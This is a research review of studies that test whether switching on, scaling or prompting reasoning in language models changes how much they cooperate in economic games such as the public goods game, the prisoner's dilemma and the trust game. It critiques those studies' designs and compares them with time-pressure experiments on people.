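Claude contributed in 93 of 100 runs of the public goods game, although it could think for up to 6,144 tokens. Thinking therefore doesn't always lead a model to choose the dominant action, even when it has plenty of tokens to work out what that action is.

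Qwen3-30B changed far more. In the dictator game with thinking off, it gave exactly half of its points every time. With thinking on, it gave an average of 9.9 points, with a standard deviation of 19.2. Giving half in a fifth of runs and nothing in the rest would produce about the same mean and standard deviation.

The dictator game result also shows that thinking did more than remove a habit of choosing Option A, because the answer in that game is a number and there are no options to order.

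It is unclear whether both conditions used the same weights, because Li and Shirado call the model "Qwen3-30B" without giving the exact version. Alibaba released a hybrid model of that size in April 2025 and separate instruct and thinking versions, each with its own weights, in July. Li and Shirado describe their conditions as one model without and with extended thinking, which suggests they used the hybrid. If they used the two later versions instead, the largest effect in this literature would come from comparing paired models and would include the effects of differences in training.

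The results of the punishment games don't fully fit the idea that thinking makes models selfish. In a single round, punishing only loses the punisher points, so a purely selfish player would never do it. Qwen punished less with thinking on than with it off, but still did so in more than half of runs. With thinking on, Claude punished less when it was the victim and about as much when it was an observer. It also became slightly more demanding in the ultimatum game, where a selfish player would accept any offer above zero. Li and Shirado's prompts left it uncertain whether players would interact again, so a model might punish in the hope of better treatment later. But Qwen kept its points in all 200 runs of the two cooperation games, where the same uncertainty applied.

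### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Affonso tested two models with thinking on and off, against the same set of partners. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated.

| Cooperation rate | Claude Haiku 4.5, off | Claude Haiku 4.5, on | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 39.8% | 39.3% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| After the partner cooperated | 68.5% | 67.9% | 54.0% | 50.1% |
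| After the partner defected | 5.1% | 3.7% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

Each overall rate comes from more than 500 plays of the games. If we treat the plays as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of thinking runs from −5.2 to +4.2 percentage points in Haiku and from −5.5 to +1.5 in Gemini. Both intervals are consistent with no effect or a small one, but not with a fall close to the size of those in Qwen.

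Gemini seems a little less forgiving with thinking on, since its cooperation after a partner's defection fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. Each figure is based on thousands of rounds, but rounds from the same game are not independent, so the difference is less certain than the sample size suggests.

A toggle could also appear to have no effect because it did not work. This is a particular concern with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which thinks by default on Google's own service. Affonso used it through a reseller, and the published settings do not show that thinking was turned off. However, the thinking version of both models scored higher in games of strategic depth, such as the beauty contest, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. So the models did play differently in the two modes, though their cooperation rates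 did not differ much.

The averages could still hide effects in individual games if thinking lowered cooperation in some and raised it in others. The games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three of the public goods game, and the El Farol bar problem, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go. What counts as cooperation is less clear in the El Farol problem than in a public goods game.

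Repeating the game could also make the effect of thinking small. A selfish player facing tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its partner's last move, does better by cooperating for most of a ten-round game than by defecting from the start. A model that thinks carefully about its own points might therefore cooperate for much of the game. Affonso's results don't rule out that thinking lowers cooperation in one-shot games, where a partner cannot respond.

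### Gemini 3 Flash, told to maximise its own points

*CoopEval*, the study by Tewolde and colleagues, is mainly about mechanisms that help selfish players cooperate, such as binding contracts. But it also has a baseline experiment without any mechanism, in which Gemini 3 Flash played four one-shot social dilemmas, once with medium reasoning and once with none. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two others:

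- In the three-player public goods game, the software multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits them evenly. A player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back from it.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player earns that number of points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns 2 more than that number and the other earns 2 less than it. Both would do well by choosing 5, but each gains by going just below the other, and this logic leads all the way down to 2.
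- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each gets 10 points. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20.

The prompt told each model that its objective was to maximise its own total points. The model gave a probability for each option instead of naming one, and the software drew the action from those probabilities. The options had neutral labels, starting with A0. In the published prompts, A0 is the cooperative choice in three of the four games and the least cooperative in the traveler's dilemma, so a habit of choosing the first option would not produce the same behaviour in every game.

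Besides the two versions of Gemini, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning, GPT-4o, and the instruct version of Qwen3-30B. They ran every combination of players three times. All the models except GPT-4o consistently defected in all four games, most often in 100% of decisions. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points in about 80% of decisions. It sometimes identified the dominant action but still randomised, and its stated reason was to stay unpredictable.

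Average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma fit this description. Gemini without reasoning earned 1.167 points per game. A player that always defects earns 1 point against another defector and 3 against a cooperator. If it faces five versions that always defect, including its own, and one that cooperates half the time, it averages (5 × 1 + 2) ÷ 6, or 1.167. Gemini with reasoning earned 1.056, but with only three repeats, the difference could come from GPT-4o's random choices.

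Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common. This removed the more cooperative GPT-4o, so the average payoff fell slightly, from 0.072 to 0.021, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

Even without reasoning, Gemini seems to have distinguished a game that rewards mutual cooperation from one that rewards defection, rather than defecting in every game. The researchers added a stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if the partner also cooperates. The two versions of Gemini earned the most on average of the six, with 4.31 points without reasoning and 3.97 with it.

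Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the failure to cooperate is not limited to reasoning models. Their evidence for this is narrow because only one model, the non-reasoning Gemini, answered directly. They prompted every other model to think step by step, so Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o wrote out their reasoning before choosing, even though they are not reasoning models.

The instruction to maximise points also makes the result hard to compare with Li and Shirado's, because their prompts gave the models no goal. Defecting is the correct answer in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game for a player told to maximise its own points. Gemini 3 Flash could find that answer without a thinking trace, perhaps because, as Tewolde and colleagues speculate, developers now train even ordinary models on reasoning traces. It hardly cooperated with reasoning off, so turning reasoning on could not lower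 its cooperation much further.

The experiment therefore shows that this model can defect without thinking. It doesn't test whether thinking would make the model less generous under a prompt that left it free to be generous. Under such a prompt, the model may cooperate often enough for thinking to reduce its cooperation, since the same model cooperated in 56.8% of decisions in Affonso's repeated games.

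### Games in which cooperation pays

Two studies used the toggle in games where even a selfish player can gain from cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues had both versions of Gemini 3 Flash play their four dilemmas with each mechanism added. The table gives average payoffs on the same 0-to-1 scale, with the researchers' margins of error.

| Mechanism | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
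| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.627 ± 0.138 | 0.650 ± 0.119 |
| Changing partners, who see the player's recent record | 0.284 ± 0.147 | 0.200 ± 0.158 |
| A mediator that can play on the players' behalf | 0.868 ± 0.071 | 0.853 ± 0.075 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 1.055 ± 0.061 | 1.138 ± 0.059 |

These are payoffs rather than cooperation rates, and a model can raise its payoff by exploiting others. Under contracts, a model's payoff can even exceed 1 because players pay each other. But the differences between the modes are small and go in both directions. If reasoning greatly reduced cooperation, the drop would probably have shown up in at least one row, most likely under repeated play, where payoffs had room to rise or fall.

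*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied a donation game in which agents gossip about each other, so a player who refuses to help may lose help from others later. In a version where agents had no memory of their own earlier reflections, the hybrid model DeepSeek-V3.1 cooperated nearly 100% of the time with thinking on and more than 90% with it off. Thinking did not reduce cooperation here and may have raised it slightly, though the rate without thinking was already so high that it had little room to rise.

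Together, these results fit better with the idea that thinking moves models towards whatever the payoffs reward than with the idea that it makes them less cooperative in every setting. The evidence for the first idea is weak, however, because neither study found a clear increase in cooperation.

### Are the gaps smaller than those between separate models?

If differences in training caused most of the gap between separately released models, we would expect a smaller gap when thinking is switched on and off in the same model. We can compare the two directly in Li and Shirado's results, because all of their models played the same games with the same prompts. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the ordinary version to the reasoning version.

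| Comparison | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 (separate models) | −79 | −76 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Flash Thinking (separate models) | −93 | −98 | −17.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (toggle) | −4 | −6 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-30B (toggle) | −100 | −64 | −40.1 |

In the first two games, switching thinking on or off has a far smaller effect in Claude than the differences between separate models, but the effect in Qwen is about as large as those differences. In the dictator game, the effect in Claude is slightly larger than the difference between GPT-4o and o1. The effect of thinking within a model is therefore not consistently smaller than the differences between models. The effects in Claude and Qwen differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the results of comparing separate models.

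In Affonso's data, the choice of model affected cooperation much more than whether thinking was on. Thinking changed cooperation by 0.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.0 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 28 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 29 points more than Haiku 4.5, although Sonnet played only against fixed strategies. Someone comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on to Gemini 3 Flash with thinking off would find a 30-point gap and might attribute it to reasoning, even though thinking accounts for only about 2 points of it.

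The effect in Qwen3-30B is the best evidence from switching thinking on and off that thinking can greatly reduce cooperation, if both conditions used the same weights. *The Memory Curse* also reports a large effect within a single model. Asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reason, rather than to give only its action, lowered its cooperation from 85.2% to 8.0% in the game where reasoning had the most effect. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated almost as often when they thought before choosing as when they did not.

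We therefore can't tell from the toggle results how much of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 comes from thinking. Thinking could account for all of the gap if it affects o1 as it affected Qwen, or very little if it affects o1 as it affected Claude. OpenAI never offered a version of o1 with thinking switched off, so nobody can run the same experiment on that model.

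## Does more thinking mean less cooperation?

In two studies that each varied one model's effort level in a social dilemma, more thinking did not consistently reduce cooperation, as we might have expected it to if thinking makes models less cooperative. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more to a public good at higher effort. Higher effort made Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperate more in some situations and less in others.

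### How researchers set the amount of thinking

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to enforce a token cap. When the reasoning trace reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, and the model gives the best answer it has at that point. A cap has no effect on a trace that would have ended sooner. If a model usually finishes reasoning about a prisoner's dilemma in 800 tokens, raising the cap from 2,000 to 8,000 will change nothing, and we would learn nothing from the unchanged cooperation rate about whether thinking affects cooperation.

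The software can also extend a trace by blocking the end marker and adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop. In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then checks again after the added "Wait" and finds the third. Muennighoff and colleagues call this combination of stopping and extending traces "budget forcing".

They tested it on a version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, extending the traces raised accuracy from 50% to 57% (two more problems) before the gains levelled off. The added word seems to matter as well as the extra length. On a separate set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2% when they blocked the end marker twice and added nothing, but stayed at 93.0% when they added "Wait" each time. This would be a problem in a cooperation study, because "Wait"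 suggests that something is wrong with the answer so far. A model about to contribute might change its answer because of the word rather than the extra thinking.

The researcher assigns the effort level but only observes how long the model thinks, and traces at the same level can differ greatly in length.

Stating a limit in the prompt gives even less control. When Muennighoff and colleagues told their model how many tokens it could use, it kept to the limit in only two of five tests, because it could not reliably count tokens. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens in total. The same could happen in any experiment that asks for a set number of reasoning steps, including Li and Shirado's with GPT-4o.

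### o3-mini at three effort levels

*Corrupted by Reasoning* ran o3-mini at low, medium and high effort in its 15-round public goods game, where agents first choose between an institution with sanctions and one without.

| Measure | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution (of 20) | 9.28 | 11.07 | 12.57 |
| Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | 7.24% | 0% | 29.52% |
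| Contributed 15 tokens or more | 0% | 10.67% | 65.71% |
| Chose sanctioning institution | 42.86% | 100% | 70.48% |
| Punishments per reward | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Mean payoff per round | 43.71 | 41.47 | 36.95 |
| Runs | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Mean contributions rose with effort, contrary to what the paper's title suggests, but the spread of contributions also changed. At low and medium effort, about nine in ten contributions were between 5 and 15 tokens, and the researchers describe these agents as sticking rigidly to a fixed amount, such as 10. At high effort, only 5% of contributions were in that range. Agents usually gave most of their tokens or kept most of them, so both generous contributions and free-riding were most common at high effort. Whether effort increased cooperation therefore depends on whether we count generous contributions or free-riding.

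The high-effort figures come from a single group, and the researchers classify its behaviour as unstable, so a second group might have contributed far more or far less. The rise from low to medium effort is better supported, with five runs at each level, but it is only 1.8 tokens.

Even this rise may not mean that the agents became more generous. At medium effort they always joined the sanctioning institution, where others could punish them for keeping their tokens, while at low effort they joined it less than half the time. Because the researchers assigned the effort level, the choice of institution is part of effort's effect, not a confounder. But if effort raised contributions mainly by changing that choice, it might not raise them in an ordinary public goods game.

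Punishment can explain why payoffs fell even as contributions rose with effort. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, so it adds 0.6 to the group's total. Without punishment, agents would earn an average of 40 + 0.6 × (mean contribution) tokens per round, assuming that agents in both institutions receive the second 20 tokens, as the published payoffs imply. For GPT-4o, which almost never punished, the formula predicts 48.2 tokens, and it earned 48.1.

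For o3-mini, the formula predicts payoffs of 45.6, 46.6 and 47.5 tokens at low, medium and high effort. The actual payoffs were lower by 1.9, 5.2 and 10.6 tokens. Rewards leave the group's total unchanged, but each token spent on punishment reduces it by four, including the three taken from the target. The shortfalls therefore correspond to about 0.5, 1.3 and 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round. The high-effort agents contributed the most but earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

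o3-mini contributed less than GPT-4o's 13.71 tokens at every effort level, so these results do not contradict the gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones. They also do not cover the step from no thinking to some, because o3-mini still thinks at low effort. Contributions could fall sharply at that step and then recover as effort rises. All seven agents also had the same effort level in every run, so we don't know how one high-effort agent would behave among low-effort partners.

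### Gemini 3 Flash and similar partners

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied whether models cooperate more when told that their partner makes decisions in a similar way. They used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Tewolde and colleagues': 2 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, varying the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

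The usual argument for defecting treats the partner's choice as fixed. A model that knows its partner is similar might instead treat its own choice as evidence of what the partner will do. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability *s*, and otherwise cooperates with probability *q* whatever the model does. The model's expected points are then:

- if it cooperates, 2*s* + 2*q*(1 − *s*)
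- if it defects, 1 + 2*q*(1 − *s*)

The terms with *q* cancel, so cooperating earns 2*s* − 1 more points than defecting. Cooperating therefore earns 0.2 points less than defecting at 40% similarity and 0.2 points more at 60%. A model that reasons this way should switch from defecting to cooperating at 50%.

Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four effort settings. At high effort it followed this rule closely, defecting below 50% similarity and cooperating above it. At low effort it switched gradually over a wider range of similarity. They noticed no other change between the settings. The range was widest at low effort, even though the lowest setting had no reasoning. But at the lowest setting they also stopped asking the model to explain its reasoning before deciding, so that comparison changes two things at once.

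Higher effort therefore made Gemini cooperate less when similarity was just below 50% and more when it was just above. A study that averaged over all similarity levels might find no effect, even though effort had changed many decisions. The Gemini result, like the toggle results from games that reward cooperation, fits the idea that thinking moves models towards whatever the payoffs favour.

However, people disagree about which choice the payoffs favor in this game. The calculation above follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent counts its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Under causal decision theory, defecting is better at any level of similarity, because the agent's choice cannot affect a partner who decides separately. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. More thinking might make such a model defect more firmly, but the effort experiment covered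 only Gemini.

Gemini may have changed so little because it could already do most of the calculation at low effort. In two other versions of the game, Kundu and colleagues increased the benefit of a cooperative partner, which lowers the switching point to 20% or 10%. At its usual low effort, Gemini cooperated nearly all the time in these versions once similarity reached between 10% and 30%. The data are also too sparse to reveal small effects, because with 10 samples per decision, a cooperation rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

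Like Tewolde and colleagues' baseline experiment, this one could not have found a fall in cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because every model tested except GPT-4o already defected almost every time when similarity was not mentioned. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in a four-player public goods game, where telling models to maximise their final earnings left contributions near zero.

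### Why trace length is a poor guide

When a model is run many times at one setting, it determines the length of each trace, and whatever makes a trace long may also affect the choice. Comparing the choices that follow long and short traces therefore doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that the apparent effect of thinking can reverse depending on how the length of the traces is varied. When they used budget forcing to vary it, longer thinking made their model more accurate. They then let the model think freely and reran each problem until the model produced a trace shorter than a set limit. This time, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that the short traces came from attempts that were on the right track from the start, and the long ones from attempts where the model made mistakes and backtracked.

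A long reasoning trace in a cooperation game might reflect indecision. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, found that people took longer to make intermediate choices than extreme ones. They argue that decision time mainly reflects how conflicted a person is, which would explain why earlier studies found both positive and negative correlations between time and cooperation. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, similarly argue that decision time also depends on how easily people can tell which option they prefer, so a fast choice is not necessarily an intuitive one.

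If models write more when they could easily choose either way, the correlation between trace length and cooperation will depend on what they usually do. Long traces will end in defection more often than short ones in a model that usually cooperates, and in cooperation more often in a model that usually defects. Both correlations could appear even if length had no effect on the choice.

The different measures can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that a model starts leaning towards cooperation early in half of its runs and stays undecided for longer in the other half, and that high effort adds 1,000 tokens to every trace.

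| Type of run | Low effort: tokens | Low effort: cooperates | High effort: tokens | High effort: cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans early | 500 | 90% | 1,500 | 95% |
| Undecided | 1,500 | 50% | 2,500 | 55% |
| Average | 1,000 | 70% | 2,000 | 75% |

Assigning high effort instead of low raises the cooperation rate by 5 percentage points, from 70% to 75%. High effort also adds 1,000 tokens, so the effect of the tokens is +5 points per 1,000. But among the low-effort runs alone, traces with 1,000 more tokens have a cooperation rate 40 points lower. Combining the runs from both effort levels does not fix this, because a straight line fitted to all four groups still slopes down by 17.5 points per 1,000 tokens, even though the extra tokens raised cooperation in every run.

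To estimate the effect of the assigned level, the researcher only has to set the level independently of anything else that could affect the choice, and then count every run. This is easy with a language model. Estimating the effect of the tokens takes three more assumptions:

- The level must change the length of the traces, and must not shorten any of them.
- The level must affect the choice only through the number of tokens. If high effort also comes with a hidden instruction that raises cooperation by 3 points, the tokens account for only 2 of the 5 points.
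- Each additional 1,000 tokens must have the same effect. Otherwise the result is an average that may not apply to any particular length.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend, because an effort level can change what a model writes as well as how much. So the o3-mini and Gemini results are best read as effects of the effort setting. Both studies compared cooperation across assigned effort levels rather than trace lengths, which avoids the problem of indecision.

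### Time limits in experiments on people

Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied whether people are more generous before they have had time to think. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), whose title Li and Shirado adapted, reported ten studies using economic games. People who decided faster cooperated more. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers also ran experiments in which they told some people to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. About half of the people under time pressure missed the limit, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

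*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. They played a four-player public goods game like Li and Shirado's, except that each person received $4, or a similar amount in local currency, and could contribute any part of it. The table shows how much more the people under time pressure contributed, in percentage points of the maximum.

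| People included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to a condition | +8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | +15.31 | +10.37 |

In the replication, time pressure had almost no effect when the researchers counted everyone, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.60 to +1.86. An apparent effect of 10 points emerged only when they excluded people who missed the time limits. This exclusion removed 65.9% of the group under time pressure but just 7.5% of the group told to wait. If slower people tend to contribute less, excluding them removes many of the less generous people from the time-pressure group but leaves them in the other.

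The results from the Danish laboratory illustrate this. The 107 people under time pressure contributed 53.5% of their money on average, less than the 61.0% contributed by those told to wait. But the 42 who met the time limit contributed 73.3%, so the other 65 contributed about 41%. Removing those 65 people, and the few who failed to wait, changed the difference from −7.5 to +13.3 percentage points.

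Counting everyone can make a real effect look smaller when many people ignore the instruction. The method from the made-up example roughly corrects for this. In the replication, 34.1% of people under time pressure decided within 10 seconds, compared with 7.5% of those told to wait, so the instruction increased the share of fast decisions by 26.6 points. Dividing −0.37 by 0.266 gives an effect of about −1.4 points for a fast decision, with an interval from about −9.8 to +7.0. The interval includes moderate effects in either direction, but not an effect of 10 points. The correction assumes that the instruction affected contributions only by moving decisions below the 10-second line. That is doubtful, because the instruction probably also hurried people who still missed the limit.

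Dropping the runs in which a language model hits its token limit would bias a comparison of effort levels in the same way, because more runs would hit the limit at high effort than at low effort. Forcing the model to answer at the limit would keep those runs in the comparison.

Later studies of people have not settled the question. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* again found an effect of time pressure only after excluding people who missed the time limits. *Is intuition really cooperative?*, a study designed to avoid this problem, found that time pressure increased cooperation. It calls its result the first independent evidence for the effect, noting that none of 12 earlier studies by groups unconnected with the original researchers had found it.

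Shorter limits have sometimes had the opposite effect. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, people with a 5-second limit contributed slightly less on average (6.20) than those with time to think (6.50). *Rethinking spontaneous giving* points out that in the earlier experiments, people could think for as long as they liked on the instruction screen before the clock started. When the researchers put the time limit on the instructions, time pressure lowered cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

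## What does prompting an ordinary model to reason show?

Asking an ordinary model to reason before it chooses can change its cooperation rate by tens of percentage points. In a one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out fifteen steps. But the request to reason also changed the wording of the prompt and the format of the reply. Similar requests in other games have sometimes made no difference or raised cooperation.

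The design works on any model, including one with no thinking mode, and it keeps the weights fixed.

### GPT-4o with up to fifteen steps

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play their four-player public goods game, with 100 trials in each condition. To prompt chain-of-thought, they asked for a reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a set number of reasoning steps listed before the chosen option. To prompt reflection, they let GPT-4o answer, then sent a second message in the same conversation: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again."

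| Condition | Reply format | Contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Plain text | 96% |
| Five or six steps | JSON | Roughly 60% lower |
| Fifteen steps | JSON | 33% |
| Reflection | Plain text | 57.7% lower |

Cooperation was 63 percentage points lower with fifteen reasoning steps than with a direct answer. The standard error is about 5 points, so chance can't explain the difference. Most of the fall had already happened by five or six steps. A 60% fall from the starting rate of 96% leaves 36% if the 60% is in percentage points, or 38% if it is relative to the starting rate, so the extra steps lowered cooperation by only a few more points.

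If both conditions had 100 trials, the 57.7% must be a relative fall, because a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. A drop from 97 contributions to 41 matches the figure, so GPT-4o probably contributed about 41% of the time after reflecting.

### What else changed besides the reasoning?

Li and Shirado explain in their preprint that they used JSON only in the chain-of-thought condition. They used plain text elsewhere because a structured format might bias comparisons between models. Format could also bias their comparison of GPT-4o with and without reasoning steps, since it changed along with the reasoning. For example, models may have seen JSON mostly in technical text, so a request for it could make a calculating answer more likely. When they compared five or six steps with fifteen, the format stayed the same and cooperation hardly changed.

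Format changes can affect choices in economic games. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and three other models in several games, including a public goods game. When they listed a set of options instead of letting the models answer freely, all four models' choices changed significantly in about half of the games. Switching from plain text to JSON is a different change, and Li and Shirado offered the same two options throughout.

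*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) compared JSON with free text in eight models that had to approve or deny requests. An emotional story shifted the decisions by −0.5% with JSON and −0.8% with free text, so the format barely changed the story's influence. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment didn't measure whether JSON made the models more or less likely to approve requests overall.

The reflection condition is better evidence against the JSON explanation, because GPT-4o replied in plain text and its contributions still fell by more than half. However, the reflection prompt itself could lower cooperation. Asking the model to respond again may suggest that its first answer was wrong, and when 97 of 100 first answers are contributions, almost any switching lowers the rate. If GPT-4o had switched 60% of the time regardless of its first choice, its contribution rate would have ended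 at about 41%. Researchers could test this by supplying Option B (keeping the points) as the model's first answer and counting how often it then switches to contributing.

Li and Shirado also discarded chain-of-thought answers that had the wrong number of steps, and prompted GPT-4o again until the number was right. If GPT-4o tended to stop early when it had decided to contribute, this rule would have removed contributions from the sample.

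The bias can't have been large, though, because wrong lengths came up only occasionally. Suppose GPT-4o missed the required length in 10% of first attempts and would have contributed in all of those 10%. Counting them would raise the cooperation rate at fifteen steps from 33% to 40%. For the true rate to be 96%, the researchers would have had to reject about 94% of first attempts. Re-prompting might also have affected the choice directly if the rejected answer stayed in the conversation, since GPT-4o could have treated the rejection as a comment on its decision.

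Another problem is that the reasoning steps can introduce a goal that the game prompt did not give GPT-4o. In the preprint's example of a five-step answer, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, compared the outcomes, and finally considered uncertainty and "ensure[d] self-interest". In the published version, the last step includes "maximizing self-interest".

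Li and Shirado describe the steps, including this one, as GPT-4o's own output. If so, the selfish goal came from the model's reasoning, and its influence on the choice is part of the effect they wanted to measure. If they had instead given GPT-4o the list and told it to follow it, they would in effect have told it to be selfish, much as Tewolde and colleagues did when they told models to maximise their own points. Even if the steps are GPT-4o's own, the result would apply only to this style of reasoning. A model asked for five steps may write a standard decision analysis, which includes an objective, and choose self-interest as that objective. Steps about fairness, or about what the other three players expect, might lead to a different choice.

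GPT-4o doesn't always cooperate less when it reasons. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral wording. GPT-4o defected in the first round in 25% of games without a reasoning step and in 5% with one. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller open model, defected more often with the reasoning step (11%) than without it (0%).

The researchers also swapped the payoffs, and GPT-4o's published defection rate rose to 70% without reasoning and 100% with it. These rates probably count the action that was defection before the swap and cooperation after it, because the paper describes GPT-4o as adjusting its strategy to the payoffs. If so, GPT-4o cooperated more with reasoning under both sets of payoffs. A repeated game gives even a selfish player a reason to start by cooperating, which may be why reasoning had the opposite effect from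 the one Li and Shirado found.

Outside economic games, *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were more honest after reasoning than when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning therefore doesn't make models more selfish in every moral choice.

### Five ordinary models in repeated games

*The Memory Curse* tested prompted reasoning on a larger scale. The study is mainly about how many past rounds players can see, which the researchers varied from 0 to 80. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, three times per setting, in a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma and a trust game.

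In both conditions, the prompt stated that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and told the model to maximise its total long-run payoff. In the reasoning condition, it then asked the model to think briefly about the rules, the past rounds and its long-term objective, and to state its reasoning before its action. In the other condition, it told the model to output only its action.

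Two of the seven models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, are reasoning models, so an instruction not to explain may not have stopped them from thinking first. The table averages the published cooperation rates of the other five: Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B. Each cell shows the average with reasoning, then the average without.

| Game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
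|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Public goods | 18% / 66% | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% | 69% / 74% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 39% / 70% | 62% / 54% | 77% / 61% | 52% / 74% |
| Trust game | 5% / 2% | 52% / 60% | 57% / 62% | 30% / 51% |
| Average | 26% / 59% | 73% / 73% | 80% / 76% | 62% / 75% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation most when the players could see no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 99.9% of decisions without reasoning and 2.7% with it. In the public goods game, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation fell from 100% to 2.9% with reasoning. The trust game is an exception, but the models hardly cooperated there even without reasoning, so their cooperation could hardly drop further. Without history, the rounds are effectively independent one-shot games, which makes them the closest match to Li and Shirado's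 experiment, where reasoning also lowered cooperation.

The setup only approximately matches a one-shot game, because the prompt still stated that the other player would see the model's choice in later rounds. However, players with no history could see nothing.

With one past round visible, the gap in the prisoner's dilemma disappeared, and all five models cooperated in 100.0% of decisions in both conditions. They almost never defected, even in the opening round, when there was no past play to react to, so they weren't simply copying a friendly partner. When they reasoned, they seem to have cooperated if a partner could respond later and often defected if it couldn't, whereas they cooperated either way when they answered directly. This fits the idea that reasoning moves models towards whatever the payoffs reward, at least in this game.

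With longer histories, the gap between cooperation with and without reasoning reappeared, but it was smaller. As the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, average cooperation fell from 80% to 62% with reasoning but only from 76% to 75% without it. This supports the paper's claim that reasoning makes a long memory more harmful. The wording of the reasoning prompt may have contributed, since only that prompt included an instruction to think about past rounds.

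The table leaves out the results for three visible rounds because the published figures without reasoning look unreliable. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good in 0% of decisions with two visible rounds, 79.2% with three and 0% with five. Its figure for three rounds with reasoning was 71.0%. Several other models' figures without reasoning also jump at three rounds towards their figures with reasoning, as they would if some of those runs had used the reasoning prompt by mistake.

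### Why Llama's fall from 100% to 6.9% is misleading

Llama-3.3-70B had the largest fall in cooperation in the paper. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, it cooperated in 100% of decisions without reasoning and 6.9% with it. The researchers selected this game because reasoning lowered Llama's cooperation most there. In the other three games, Llama cooperated in 100% of decisions under both prompts.

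The researchers selected the worst game for every model in this way. They argue that an average over all four games would hide the effect, because some models always cooperate in the easier ones. Such ceiling effects are a real problem, but choosing each model's largest fall exaggerates the typical effect. The selected falls average 47 percentage points across the seven models, while the average over all 28 combinations of model and game is a fall of about 10 points. Reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28, made no difference in 7 and raised it in 4. The largest rise was for Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game, from 0% cooperation without reasoning to 53% with it.

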